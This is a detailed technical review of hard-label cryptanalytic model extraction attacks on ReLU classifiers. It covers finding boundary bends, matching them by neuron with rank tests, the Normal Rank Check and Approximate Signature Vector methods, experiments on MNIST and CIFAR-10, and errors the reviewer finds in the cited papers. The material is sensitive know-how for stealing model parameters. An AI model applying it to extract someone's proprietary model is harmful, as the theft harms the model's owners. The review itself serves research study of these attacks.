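|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512-2-1 | 1,029 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.8 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2048-4-1 | 8,201 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 11.9 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
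| 25120-4-1 | 100,489 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 107 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 50240-2-1 | 100,485 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 83 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 32-2-2-1 | 75 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.2 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 512-2-2-1 | 1,035 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.2 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1024-2-2-1 | 2,059 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 5.9 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

Every attack finished within several hours on a single processor core. Every label agreement the paper reports for these networks, at either precision, is at least 99.98%.

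Even with agreement this high, the copy's outputs can be noticeably wrong. For the 25120-4-1 network, a search precision of 10⁻¹⁴ gave 99.98% agreement, but the copy's outputs could be off by as much as 0.13. A precision of 10⁻¹⁶ lowered that bound to about 0.0001 and raised the agreement to 100%. Chen and colleagues obtained these bounds by comparing the copy's parameters with the victim's and calculating how far the differences could grow from layer to layer. An attacker can check only the agreement, because they don't have the victim's parameters.

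The largest networks attacked have about 100,000 parameters but at most four hidden neurons. Nearly all of the parameters are weights between the inputs and the hidden neurons, and the work required for the attack grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. The 784-128-1 network from the 2020 score-based attack has about the same number of parameters but 32 times as many hidden neurons. Attacking it this way would take 2¹⁴⁶ queries, by the formulas above.

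The other experiments used trained image classifiers. Because the attack handles only two classes, Chen and colleagues split the ten digits of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten numerals, into five pairs and trained a 784-2-1 network to tell each pair apart. They did the same with the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10, using 3072-2-1 networks. With a search precision of 10⁻¹⁴, the results were:

| | MNIST pairs | CIFAR-10 pairs |
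|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the victims | 85% to 95% | 69% to 84% |
| Parameters | 1,573 | 6,149 |
| Queries (millions) | 1.3 | 4.9 to 5.1 |
| Largest parameter error, best network | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Largest parameter error, worst network | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The paper leaves out the label agreement for these ten networks to save space. Training made the extraction less precise in most cases, but the attack still recovered all the weights to about three decimal places or better. Some of the victim networks were poor classifiers, such as those for bird against cat and deer against dog, which were right only 69% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Two hidden neurons are probably too few for the task, so these experiments give little evidence about networks that someone would want to steal.

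### Networks outside the attack's reach

The attack is limited to networks with a single output and few neurons. It also requires each hidden neuron to be the only active one in its layer somewhere on the decision boundary, and more computing power wouldn't remove this requirement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons may not meet it and leave recovering them from other activation patterns to future work. If one neuron is active on every input, no other neuron in its layer can be active alone, so the attack can't recover any of the others.

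For a network with one hidden layer, the signs of the output weights determine whether the required patterns can occur. When a single neuron is active on the boundary, its positive value times its output weight must cancel the output bias, so every output weight must have the opposite sign to the output bias. If the signs were independent coin flips, a network with two hidden neurons would meet this condition one time in four, and one with four hidden neurons would meet it one time in 16.

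All ten trained classifiers must have met this condition, since the attack succeeded on them. If the signs were random, the chance of that would be about one in a million, so something in the training or the choice of networks must have favoured suitable signs. The paper doesn't discuss how common such signs are. It also doesn't give a failure rate for the random networks, so the experiments show that the attack can work on networks of these sizes but not how often it does.

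Changing one sign in the two-neuron example from the beginning of the report is enough to defeat the attack. Let

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 2.

Where only neuron 2 is active, f(x) = −x₂ − 2, which is always negative, so the boundary never enters that region. However many boundary points the attacker collects, none will be the one that the method needs for neuron 2. Neuron 2 still affects the labels, because the boundary follows the line x₁ = 1 while x₂ is negative and turns onto 2x₁ − x₂ = 2 when x₂ becomes positive. The bend at (1, 0) is a dual point of neuron 2, and the polynomial-time attack recovers weights from such points.

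## Bends in the boundary and the weights of the first layer

The decision boundary between two classes can change direction only where a neuron switches on or off, so every bend lies on a critical hyperplane. Carlini and colleagues (Eurocrypt 2025) use these bends to find critical points that could not otherwise be seen from labels. Two bends are enough to recover a first-layer neuron's weights up to a constant factor. The attacker no longer needs to find places where a neuron is the only active one in its layer, or try every combination of boundary pieces.

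With more than two classes, the boundary also has corners where it meets the region of a third class. No neuron switches on or off at these corners, and the attacker can recognise them because a third label appears nearby.

### The search for a dual point

The search has five steps, illustrated here in two dimensions with the network from the end of the previous section, f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 2. The network's boundary bends at (1, 0).

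1. The attacker picks two inputs with different labels, say (0, −1) with label 0 and (2, −1) with label 1. A binary search between them leads to the boundary point (1, −1), which Carlini and colleagues call x_left.
2. From there the attacker takes a step in a random direction, for example to (1.5, −0.4), which has label 1.
3. A second binary search runs from this new input to whichever starting input has the other label, here (0, −1). It finds another boundary point, (1, −0.6).
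4. The attacker walks along the line through the two boundary points. Both lie on the same flat piece, so the line stays on the boundary until the piece ends. Here that happens at (1, 0), the dual point.
5. A little further along the line, at (1, 0.2), f is −0.2, so the line has left the boundary. The attacker searches for the boundary nearby and finds it again at (1.1, 0.2). This point beyond the bend is x_right.

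In step 4, the attacker can check whether the line is still on the boundary by querying two inputs, one a tiny distance to each side of the line. If their labels differ, the boundary passes between them. The attacker can double the distance walked until the labels agree, then use binary search to find where the line leaves the boundary.

The attacker then measures the normals at x_left and x_right with the stepping routine described earlier. In the example they are (1, 0) and (2, −1), up to length. This step takes far more queries than any other part of the search. For a CIFAR-10 image, measuring the two normals takes about 246,000 queries, while finding the bend takes at most a few hundred.

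Bends in wide networks are usually slight. If 128 active neurons contribute equally to the gradient, in unrelated directions, switching one off turns the normal by about 1/√128 of a radian, or 5°. The line in step 4 then separates from the boundary by only 0.09 for every unit walked past the bend, so the attacker detects the bend slightly after passing it. The attacker can correct this error by using the two normals to compute where the pieces meet. In the example, x_right and its normal give the equation 2x₁ − x₂ = 2 for the second piece, which the line x₁ = 1 meets at exactly (1, 0).

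The search can also fail if the random step is too long. The second boundary point may then lie on a different flat piece, so that the line between the two points leaves the boundary immediately, and the attacker has to try a shorter step. If x_right is too far beyond the bend, a second neuron may have changed state along the way, and the two normals then mix the effects of both neurons. The search as described also requires the random step to end at a point with one of the two starting labels. With more than two classes, the point may have a third label, and the attacker can then step in another direction.

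### Why one bend isn't enough

Let w be the weights of a first-layer neuron and b its bias, and let g be the number by which the later layers multiply the neuron's value near the bend. When several classes are possible, f stands for the difference between the two tied outputs. On the side where the neuron is active, f contains an extra term g·(w·x + b), so the gradients on the two sides satisfy

n_on = n_off + g·w.

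An attacker who could measure both gradients in full would subtract one from the other and get a multiple of w. In the two-dimensional example, the true gradients are (2, 0) and (2, −1). Subtracting the first from the second gives (0, −1), which is −1 times the weights (0, 1) of neuron 2.

Labels reveal the directions of the gradients but not their lengths. An attacker who writes the measured normals as (1, 0) and (2, −1) gets a difference of (1, −1), which isn't a multiple of the weights. If m₁ and m₂ are the measured normals, the attacker knows only that

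g·w = p·m₁ + q·m₂

for some unknown numbers p and q. The weight vector must therefore lie in the plane that the two normals span. This is still a lot of information. For a neuron with 3,072 inputs, the direction of w has 3,071 unknown ratios, and a single bend leaves just one number undetermined.

Geometrically, with three inputs, two flat pieces of the boundary meet in a straight crease. The neuron's critical plane contains this crease but could be at any angle around it, like a door on its hinge. With d₀ inputs, the crease is the dual space, which has d₀ − 2 dimensions. The attacker can calculate it from one dual point s, because it consists of s plus all directions perpendicular to both normals.

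As Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, finding more dual points on the same crease wouldn't be enough to determine the direction of w. The difference between two such points is perpendicular to w, so each difference gives one linear equation for the weights. At most d₀ − 2 of these equations are independent, and the attacker needs d₀ − 1.

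A calculated dual space extends indefinitely, although the pieces of the boundary on either side of it end somewhere. Ito and colleagues point out that distant points in this space need not lie on the network's actual boundaries. For a first-layer neuron, they still lie on the neuron's critical hyperplane, which is flat across the whole input space, so the attacker can combine dual spaces from places that are far apart.

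### Recovering a neuron from two bends

A second bend of the same neuron gives another plane that contains w. If the two planes are different, they share only one line through the origin, and this line gives the direction of the weights. The calculation is easy to follow in the 3-3-1 network

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₃ − 2) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − 2x₃) − 4.

The attacker wants the weights of neuron 1, which are w = (1, 0, 1) with bias −2. Suppose the search has found two of its bends:

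| | Bend A | Bend B |
|---|---|---|
| Dual point | (−1, 4, 3) | (2, 2, 0) |
| Other active neurons | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| Gradient with neuron 1 inactive | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, −2) |
| Gradient with neuron 1 active | (2, 1, 2) | (2, 2, 0) |
| Measured normals, up to length | (0, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −1) |

The attacker has only the first and last rows. The two normals at bend A span all vectors whose first and third coordinates are equal. Those at bend B span all vectors whose second coordinate is the first minus the third. A vector in both spans has equal first and third coordinates, so its second coordinate is zero and it is a multiple of (1, 0, 1).

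The dual spaces lead to the same answer. In three dimensions, the cross product of two vectors a and b is

a × b = (a₂b₃ − a₃b₂, a₃b₁ − a₁b₃, a₁b₂ − a₂b₁),

and it is perpendicular to both of them. A dual space is perpendicular to its two normals, so it runs along their cross product:

- at bend A, (0, 1, 0) × (2, 1, 2) = (2, 0, −2)
- at bend B, (1, 1, 0) × (0, 1, −1) = (−1, 1, 1)

The neuron's weights are perpendicular to both dual spaces, which gives

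(2, 0, −2) × (−1, 1, 1) = (2, 0, 2),

or twice the true weights.

Either dual point gives the bias, because the neuron's value is zero there. At bend A, the weights (2, 0, 2) contribute 2·(−1) + 2·3 = 4, so the bias must be −4. Bend B also gives −4. The attacker has recovered the neuron's signature, with weights and bias both twice the originals. The attacker can't tell these values from (−2, 0, −2) with bias 4, and so must still find the neuron's sign.

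With more than three inputs, the attacker solves a system of linear equations instead of taking a cross product. The weight vector w must be perpendicular to every direction in either dual space, which determines it up to a factor. Carlini and colleagues describe this step as finding a vector that, together with the two dual spaces, spans the input space, but taken literally, almost any vector meets that description.

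This method needs two different dual spaces for each neuron. Carlini and colleagues say the two will differ "unless we are exceptionally unlucky". That seems reasonable for a large network, because the boundary usually meets a neuron's critical hyperplane in many places, with different combinations of other neurons active. Very small networks can fail to meet this requirement even without bad luck. In the two-dimensional example, (1, 0) is the only bend on neuron 2's critical line, and the boundary never meets neuron 1's line.

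The same problem affects every network with one hidden layer of two neurons and a single output. Neuron 1 can bend the boundary only where its value is zero and neuron 2's contribution cancels the output bias. This fixes the value of neuron 2, so all of neuron 1's bends belong to one dual space. The two-bend method therefore can't recover the 784-2-1 and 3072-2-1 classifiers that the exponential-time attack extracted.

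### Testing whether two bends share a neuron

The calculation so far assumes that both bends come from the same neuron. The labels don't show whether they do, so the attacker needs a test. If both bends come from the same first-layer neuron, both dual spaces lie in its critical hyperplane, so their directions together span at most d₀ − 1 of the input space's d₀ dimensions. If the bends come from different neurons, the combined directions normally span all d₀.

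Chen, Tang and colleagues perform an equivalent test on the normals. They write the four normals of the two bends as the rows of a matrix N and check its rank, which is the number of independent rows. Two planes that share the direction w contain at most three independent directions between them, so a rank below 4 indicates a match. For two genuine bends, the two tests are related by

dimension of the combined directions = d₀ − 4 + rank(N).

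At bends A and B, the four normals have rank 3. The formula gives 3 − 4 + 3 = 2, which is less than the three input dimensions, so the test reports a match.

But with three inputs the test reports a match for every pair of bends. Each dual space contributes d₀ − 2 independent directions, so together they have at most 2d₀ − 4. To fill the input space, they need

2d₀ − 4 ≥ d₀, which means d₀ ≥ 4.

In three dimensions, each dual space is a line, so it contributes only one direction. Two directions cannot span the whole space, whichever neurons they belong to.

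The network above has such a false match. Neuron 2 has a bend at (0, 0, −2), whose dual space runs along (1, 0, 0). This direction and bend A's direction, (2, 0, −2), span only two dimensions, although the bends belong to different neurons. The positions of the lines show that the match is false. Bend A's line lies entirely at x₂ = 4 and the other at x₂ = 0, so they never meet. They also aren't parallel, so no plane contains both.

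With three inputs, the attacker must also check that the two lines lie in one plane, which requires the vector between the two dual points to be perpendicular to the candidate weights. For bends A and B, that vector is (−3, 2, 3), and its dot product with the candidate weights (2, 0, 2) is −6 + 6 = 0. For the false pair, the vector is (−1, 4, 5) and the candidate weights are a multiple of (0, 1, 0), so the dot product isn't zero.

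Carlini and colleagues explain their method with lines in three dimensions, and correctly note that two arbitrary lines are extremely unlikely to lie in a common plane. However, a test that compares only directions can't detect whether they do. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, go further and state that the converse also holds: if the combined directions fail to fill the input space, the neurons must be the same. That is false with three inputs. The mistake has little practical effect on the first layer of an image classifier, which has hundreds or thousands of inputs.

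Another false match can occur with any number of inputs. If two neurons bend the boundary at different edges of the same flat piece, both bends have that piece's normal in common. The four normals then have rank 3 at most, even though the neurons are different. In the example, neuron 3 has a bend at (2, 2, 1), with a dual space along (−2, 2, 1). It shares with bend A the piece of boundary where 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ = 8. Combining the two bends gives

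(2, 0, −2) × (−2, 2, 1) = (4, 2, 4),

a multiple of the shared normal (2, 1, 2) and not the weights of any neuron. Checking the positions doesn't help here, because both lines lie in the plane of the shared piece.

Chen, Tang and colleagues describe this weakness and recommend checking for nearly identical normals before accepting a match. For the first layer, the attacker can reject every pair of bends on the same piece. A flat piece crosses a critical hyperplane in only one dual space, so such a pair either comes from two different neurons or repeats the same dual space. The attacker can't determine the weights from either kind of pair.

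Measured normals contain small errors, so their rank is never exactly 3. Attackers therefore use the smallest singular value of the matrix, which is zero when the rows are dependent and close to zero when they are nearly dependent. Chen, Tang and colleagues tried this on 10,000 dual points from the 3072-256×3-64-10 network that Carlini and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. The smallest singular value was below 10⁻⁸ for every pair from the same neuron, and they report that it was close to 1 for other pairs. In the first layer, the test found all the true pairs, and 99.98% of the pairs it accepted were correct. The normals came from the victim's gradients, so the result shows how well the geometry separates neurons when the measurements are nearly perfect.

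Chen, Tang and colleagues also recovered the first layer of a smaller network without using the gradients. The network was trained on MNIST and had 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons. They used only labels to find the bends, match them and solve for the weights. This took about 21 million queries, and the largest error in any parameter was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. They also ran the matching method of Carlini and colleagues with the same number of queries, which was practically as accurate but took 55 minutes instead of three. The two-bend method therefore works with real label queries, at least on a first layer of this size.

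The attacker has to collect many more than two bends per neuron, because each search finds a neuron at random. If all 256 first-layer neurons of the CIFAR-10 network were equally likely to be found, the attacker would need about 2,100 first-layer bends to find each neuron at least twice. The search also finds bends from the other three hidden layers, which raises the total. Carlini and colleagues report that a few thousand dual points were enough for the early layers of this network.

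### Setting aside bends from later layers

Neurons in later layers bend the decision boundary too, and a single bend doesn't show which layer it comes from. Suppose a second-layer neuron computes y₁ + 2y₂ − 3, where y₁ and y₂ are the outputs of two first-layer neurons with weights w₁ and w₂. Its gradient with respect to the input is w₁ + 2w₂ where both first-layer neurons are active, and w₁ where only the first is active. The neuron's critical surface therefore has a different normal in each region, so the test usually finds no direction common to two of its bends.

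Carlini and colleagues separate the first layer's bends from the rest by grouping bends that match. They compare each new bend with one member of every existing group, add it to a group if the two match, and start a new group otherwise. At the end, they keep only groups with more than one bend. Most bends from later layers remain alone, and the attacker sets them aside until the earlier layers are known.

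Some bends from later layers can still end up in a group. If two bends of a second-layer neuron occur where the same first-layer neurons are active, the neuron's critical surface has the same normal at both. The test then accepts them, and the attacker calculates a first-layer neuron that doesn't exist. In a layer of 256 neurons, two distant inputs will rarely have the same activation pattern, but in a narrow layer this can happen often.

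A real first-layer neuron's critical hyperplane is flat across the whole input space, while a false candidate's is correct only in one region. The attacker can therefore find a distant point where the decision boundary crosses the candidate hyperplane and check whether the boundary bends there. Ito and colleagues' 2026 attack uses a check of this kind to reject false candidates. One crossing without a bend doesn't prove a candidate false, because the later layers may block the neuron's effect there, but a candidate that never bends the boundary outside one region is almost certainly false.

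Once the attacker knows the first layer, they evaluate its neurons at every dual point collected so far. If one of these neurons is zero at a point, the bend there comes from the first layer, and the attacker discards the point. The bends at the remaining points come from deeper neurons, except for any caused by first-layer neurons the attacker missed.

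## Recovering deeper layers and sorting bends by neuron

A second-layer neuron's critical surface bends in the input space but is flat in the space of the first layer's outputs. An attacker who has recovered the first layer can compute those outputs for any input. Carlini and colleagues therefore convert the remaining dual points into these outputs and repeat the first-layer method there, then do the same for each later layer. Beyond the first layer, though, an attacker can recover only some of a neuron's weights from a single bend. Sorting these bends by neuron also takes so much computation that a 2026 paper is largely about speeding it up.

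### Carrying a bend through the recovered layers

Suppose the attacker knows every layer before the target layer, including the signs, and the target layer receives d numbers y₁, …, y_d. Near a dual point, the recovered layers act as a single linear map

y = Fx + c,

where F has one row for each of the d neurons that feed the target layer. The attacker finds F by evaluating the recovered neurons at the dual point and noting which are active. A target neuron computes w·y + b, with the same w and b everywhere.

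The second-layer neuron from the previous section, y₁ + 2y₂ − 3, shows the effect. In terms of y₁ and y₂, its critical surface always lies on the line y₁ + 2y₂ = 3. But where the first-layer neuron that outputs y₂ is inactive, y₂ is zero, so the attacker sees only the point y₁ = 3 on this line. Bends in that region therefore contain no information about the weight 2.

To carry over a dual space, the attacker multiplies each of its directions δ by F. Normals follow a different rule. If the boundary is G·y + B = 0 in terms of y, its normal in the input space is

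m = FᵀG,

so the attacker has to solve this equation for G. In their text, Carlini and colleagues instead apply the forward map to the measured normal. That gives FFᵀG, which usually points in a different direction from G. Their printed algorithm maps the dual space itself, which is correct.

Each inactive neuron in the previous layer makes one row of F zero, so every direction carried through F has a zero in that coordinate. Carlini and colleagues call the result a partial dual space. If a of the d inputs are active and F has rank a, the partial dual space has a − 2 dimensions.

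### A test for partial dual spaces

In deeper layers, Carlini and colleagues compare the combined rank of two bends' dual spaces with the number of inputs that are active at either bend. A lower rank indicates a match. The first-layer rule, under which two bends match if their dual spaces together fail to fill the input space, would not work here. Any input that is inactive at both bends is zero in every direction, so the two spaces could never fill all d dimensions, whichever neurons they came from.

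Consider a target layer with eight inputs and two bends, P and Q:

| | Bend P | Bend Q |
|---|---|---|
| Active inputs | 1 to 6 | 3 to 8 |
| Dimensions of the partial dual space | 4 | 4 |

Each of the eight inputs is active at one or both of the bends. If the bends come from different neurons, the two four-dimensional spaces normally have no direction in common, so their combined rank is 4 + 4 = 8. If they come from the same neuron, every direction in both spaces is perpendicular to its weight vector w, so the combined rank is at most 7. It is normally exactly 7, so only one direction is perpendicular to both spaces, and that is the direction of w. The attacker therefore learns all eight weights up to a common factor, although each bend alone gives only six.

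The result depends on the inputs that are active at both bends, here 3 to 6. Let N be the matrix of the four normals, as before, but restricted to these shared inputs. The formula from the first layer becomes

combined rank = (inputs active at either bend) − 4 + rank(N).

For P and Q this gives 8 if N has rank 4, and 7 if it has rank 3.

With fewer than four shared inputs, N has fewer than four columns, so its rank can't reach 4 and every pair appears to match. For example, if Q's active inputs were 4 to 8, its partial dual space would have three dimensions. Combined with P's four, the total would be at most 7, even for different neurons. Carlini and colleagues' algorithm, as printed, doesn't check for this. Chen, Tang and colleagues skip any pair with fewer than four shared inputs. Such pairs made up only 0.0005% of all pairs in the second layer of the CIFAR-10 network.

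### How many bends each neuron needs

Bends P and Q cover all eight inputs, but in a wide layer some inputs are usually inactive at both of two bends. If each input is active at half of a neuron's bends, independently of the others, the chance that a given input is inactive at all k bends is 2⁻ᵏ. With 256 inputs, one weight is still missing on average after eight bends. After 15 bends, the chance that any weight is missing falls below 1%. To reach the same confidence for a whole layer of 256 neurons, with 65,536 weights, the attacker needs about 23 bends per neuron. Doubling the width adds only one or two bends per neuron, which is why Carlini and colleagues say the number needed is on the order of log d.

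Their estimate assumes that active and inactive inputs are evenly distributed, but they found that some neurons in their trained network are almost dead, meaning they are rarely active. Suppose one input is active at only one bend in 10,000. The attacker then needs about 10,000 bends from a target neuron to expect to see its weight for that input once, or about 2.6 million bends for 256 target neurons. Carlini and colleagues report that the later layers of their network can require millions of dual points.

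Most of these bends give the attacker no new information. Ito and colleagues instead search for bends that reveal the missing weights. An attacker could also leave such a weight at zero, and the copy would be wrong only on the rare inputs that activate the neuron in question. But on those inputs, the error would also affect the recovery of every later layer.

### From matching pairs to neurons

Carlini and colleagues build a graph with one node for each dual point and an edge between every two points that pass the test. Ideally, the bends of each target neuron form a separate clique, in which every node has an edge to every other, and bends from later layers have no edges.

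In practice, rounding errors produce a false match in about one pair in a million. A million dual points form 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so the graph would contain about 500,000 false edges. If the attacker treated everything connected by edges as one neuron, these false edges would merge most of the groups. In a clique, every pair must match, so a stray bend could join a neuron's 20 bends only by falsely matching all 20. Carlini and colleagues found that the errors are typically independent, which makes this extremely unlikely.

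Without this requirement, a sorting rule can merge different neurons, as score-based attacks show. In these attacks, a critical point directly gives the ratios of a neuron's weights for all active inputs. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the original sorting rule in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*. It links two points if enough of these ratios agree and treats each connected group as one neuron. TraintoDefend, a defence that trains neurons to have similar weights, causes this rule to merge different neurons. On six protected networks, the original rule recovered none of the first-layer signatures. Wu and colleagues recovered all of them by fitting a single scale to all the weights that two points share and checking that the biases also agreed.

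A few pairs of bends from different neurons still pass the rank test, so Carlini and colleagues also check bends three at a time. Three bends of one neuron must all be consistent with the same weight vector. When three bends match by accident, each pair usually gives a different vector, so the three dual spaces together reach full rank and the attacker discards all three bends. In their experiment, this check removed every remaining false match.

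Cliques and triples don't help against the false matches between neurons that bend the same flat piece, because those errors aren't independent. Every pair and every triple of these bends matches, so the bends form a clique whose apparent weight vector is just the piece's normal.

This problem is harder to spot in deeper layers. Written in terms of y, a piece of the boundary depends only on which neurons are active in the target layer and later, so pieces far apart in the input space can lie on the same hyperplane. Ito and colleagues list this as a source of false signatures specific to label-only attacks, and reject candidates by comparing them with the boundary normals already collected. They also warn that in deeper layers, bends of different neurons can pass the rank test when activation patterns are lopsided.

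### Why sorting takes so long

For n dual points, there are about n²/2 pairs to test. For each pair, Carlini and colleagues combine the directions of both dual spaces into a matrix with about 2d rows and d columns and compute its smallest singular value. A singular value decomposition of this size takes on the order of d³ operations, so sorting takes on the order of n²d³.

In the 2025 experiment on the CIFAR-10 network, the smallest singular values separated bends of the same neuron from bends of different neurons almost perfectly. Most recovered neurons were accurate to at least 18 bits, or about five decimal digits. But the experiment supplied the attack on each layer with perfect copies of the earlier layers. Chen, Tang and colleagues report that the timed run also skipped the sorting and took the neurons' identities from the victim network instead.

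Carlini and colleagues estimated that a simple version of the sorting would take weeks for a million dual points. Later measurements suggest that this is optimistic. Chen, Tang and colleagues used the original test to find first-layer matches among 200 dual points from all four layers of the same network. The 18,476 comparisons took nearly 12 hours, or 2.3 seconds each. For 100,000 dual points, they extrapolate to about 826,000 hours (94 years) for the first layer, which has 3,072 inputs, and about 94,000 hours (almost 11 years) for the second, which has 256.

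### The Normal Rank Check

Checking the rank of N gives the same answer much more cheaply, because N has only four rows. Chen, Tang and colleagues call this the Normal Rank Check, and beyond the first layer they carry it out as follows:

1. Discard the dual points that belong to recovered layers.
2. At each remaining point, solve m = FᵀG for both measured normals, which gives their entries for the active inputs.
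3. Pick one unsorted point as a seed and compare it with every other unsorted point. For each comparison, keep the inputs that are active at both points, rescale the four shortened normals to length 1, and compute the smallest singular value of the resulting matrix.
4. If this value is below a small threshold, put the point in the seed's group. Remove the finished group and choose a new seed.

Here are possible normals for bends P and Q from the eight-input case, with dashes for the inactive inputs:

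| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, first normal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| P, second normal | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Q, first normal | – | – | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q, second normal | – | – | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

On inputs 3 to 6, subtracting the first normal from the second gives (1, 1, 1, 1) at both bends. The four rows of N are therefore linearly dependent, N has rank 3, and the bends match. The same subtraction on the other inputs gives 2 and 3 at bend P and −1 and 4 at bend Q, so the complete signature is (2, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 4). The normals in the table are already scaled so that subtraction works, but with real measurements the attacker would first have to solve for the scaling factors that make the two bends agree on the shared inputs. If Q's second normal had −1 instead of 1 for input 5, no choice of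 factors would work, and N would have rank 4.

Once several layers have been recovered, Step 2 may not fully determine the normals. Suppose 110 neurons are active in the first layer and 130 in the second. The 130 outputs of the second layer can vary in at most 110 independent ways, so at least 20 directions of G have no effect on the measured normal. Chen, Tang and colleagues then take the shortest solution, which leaves out the unknown part of G. In the CIFAR-10 network, this happened at 1.44% of the candidate points for the third layer and 14.23% for the fourth.

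They tested the check on the 10,000 dual points from the previous section:

| Layer | Accepted pairs that were correct | True pairs that the check found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.96% | 100% |
| 3 | 99.95% | 99.36% |
| 4 | 100% | 88.55% |

Chen, Tang and colleagues state that the smallest singular value was below 10⁻⁸ for all pairs from the same neuron. This can't have been true of every pair in the fourth layer, where the check missed more than a tenth of them. Missed pairs do less damage than false ones, because the attacker can make up for them by collecting more bends. For the fourth layer, about 1.2 times as many dual points were enough.

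### The Approximate Signature Vector

With a second method, Chen, Tang and colleagues estimate the neuron's weights from a single bend, so that they can compare two bends by comparing two vectors. If n₁ and n₂ are the normals at the bend, scaled to length 1, the estimate is

v = n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂.

Removing from n₁ the part that points along n₂ leaves a vector v that is perpendicular to n₂ and lies in the plane of the two normals. The neuron's weight vector w lies in the same plane, so if w is also perpendicular to n₂, v points exactly along w or opposite to it.

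In the three-input network from the previous section, neuron 1 has the weights (1, 0, 1). At bend A, the normals were (2, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 0), and v is a multiple of (1, 0, 1), which is exactly right. At bend B, the normals were (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), and v is a multiple of (2, 1, 1), which is 30° off.

In general, if n₂ is the normal on the neuron's inactive side and c is the cosine of the angle between w and n₂, the angle φ between v and w satisfies

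cos φ = √(1 − c²).

At bend B, c is −½ and cos φ is about 0.87. In high dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so c is usually small. For random unit weight vectors with d inputs, the average of c² is 1/d. Chen, Tang and colleagues use this to prove that 1 − cos φ is at most 1/d on average.

They also measured the average in trained networks:

| Network and layer | Inputs d | Bound 1/d | Measured average of 1 − cos φ |
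|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, layer 1 | 3,072 | 0.0003 | 0.0032 |
| CIFAR-10, layers 2 and 3 | 256 | 0.0039 | 0.0083 and 0.0087 |
| CIFAR-10, layer 4 | 256 | 0.0039 | 0.0173 |
| MNIST, layer 1 | 64 | 0.0156 | 0.0161 |
| MNIST, layers 2 to 4 | 64 | 0.0156 | 0.056 to 0.067 |

Every measured average is above the bound. In the deeper layers, inactive inputs probably explain part of the difference, because they reduce the number of dimensions. They can't explain it in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, where no inputs are inactive and the average is still ten times the bound. Training evidently makes weights less random than the proof assumes. Even so, the average in that network's second layer corresponds to an angle of only about 7°, while unrelated vectors with the same number of entries are usually close to 90° apart.

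The attacker can't tell from labels which normal comes from the neuron's active side, so they compute v both ways at each bend. For each pair of bends, they compare all four combinations and keep the smallest value of 1 − |cos| as the score. To set a threshold without knowing the neurons, they plot the scores for a small sample of bends. The scores form two clusters, and for the CIFAR-10 network a threshold of 0.2 separates them.

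With a threshold of 0.2, two vectors match if their directions are less than about 37° apart. This could be a problem on a network trained with TraintoDefend, since similar weights would give similar estimates. Wu and colleagues studied only raw outputs, so their results don't show whether this happens when only labels are available. The Normal Rank Check should work better because it tests for an exact common direction.

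The estimate also becomes unreliable when two bends share few active inputs. With fewer than ten shared active inputs, only 20% of the matches in the third layer and 26% in the fourth were correct. With ten or more, 98.92% and 94.60% were correct. Chen, Tang and colleagues therefore exclude pairs with fewer than ten, which discards about 9% of the third layer's dual points and 21% of the fourth's.

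In return, two neurons that bend the same flat piece don't cause errors in the estimates, because v depends on the neuron's weights and not on the normal that the bends share. The attacker therefore doesn't need to search for identical normals. The abstract of the paper's first version, from June 2026, mentioned only this method. The August version uses the Approximate Signature Vector for the first and fourth layers of the 64-wide MNIST network, and the Normal Rank Check, which was over 99% precise there, for the second and third. The paper also applies the estimates to convolutional networks.

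### How much faster the new tests are

Chen, Tang and colleagues timed all three tests at finding first-layer matches in the CIFAR-10 network, using dual points from all four layers. They ran the original test on 200 dual points and estimated its time for the larger sets:

| Dual points | Original test | Normal Rank Check | Approximate Signature Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11.8 hours | 3.6 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
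| 1,000 | about 245 hours | 71 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 2,000 | about 847 hours | 265 seconds | 68 seconds |

None of the completed runs made a false match, and the new tests found at least 99.5% of the true pairs. For 2,000 dual points, the Approximate Signature Vector was about 45,000 times faster than the original test, whose running time was estimated.

The new tests help most on the first layer of this network, because it has the most inputs. The original test takes about d³ operations per pair, while both new tests take about d per pair, plus d³ operations once per dual point to solve for the normals. On the second layer of the MNIST network, with 64 inputs and about 300,000 dual points, the whole signature recovery took 4.2 hours with the Normal Rank Check. With the original test, it would have taken an estimated 1,479 hours, about 350 times as long.

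In the worst case, the new tests reduce the sorting from n²d³ operations to nd³ + n²d. Chen, Tang and colleagues claim nd³ for the average case, assuming the dual points are spread evenly over d neurons. Each seed then removes n/d points from the pool, so the sorting takes about nd/2 comparisons in total.

The paper's counts don't support that assumption. For n = 300,000 dual points and d = 64 neurons, nd/2 is about 10 million, but sorting the points took 2.65 billion comparisons. The likely reason is that the pool also contains bends from later layers. These match almost nothing, so a seed from a later layer usually removes only itself. The number of comparisons therefore stays much closer to n² than to n, and most of the gain comes from making each comparison faster.

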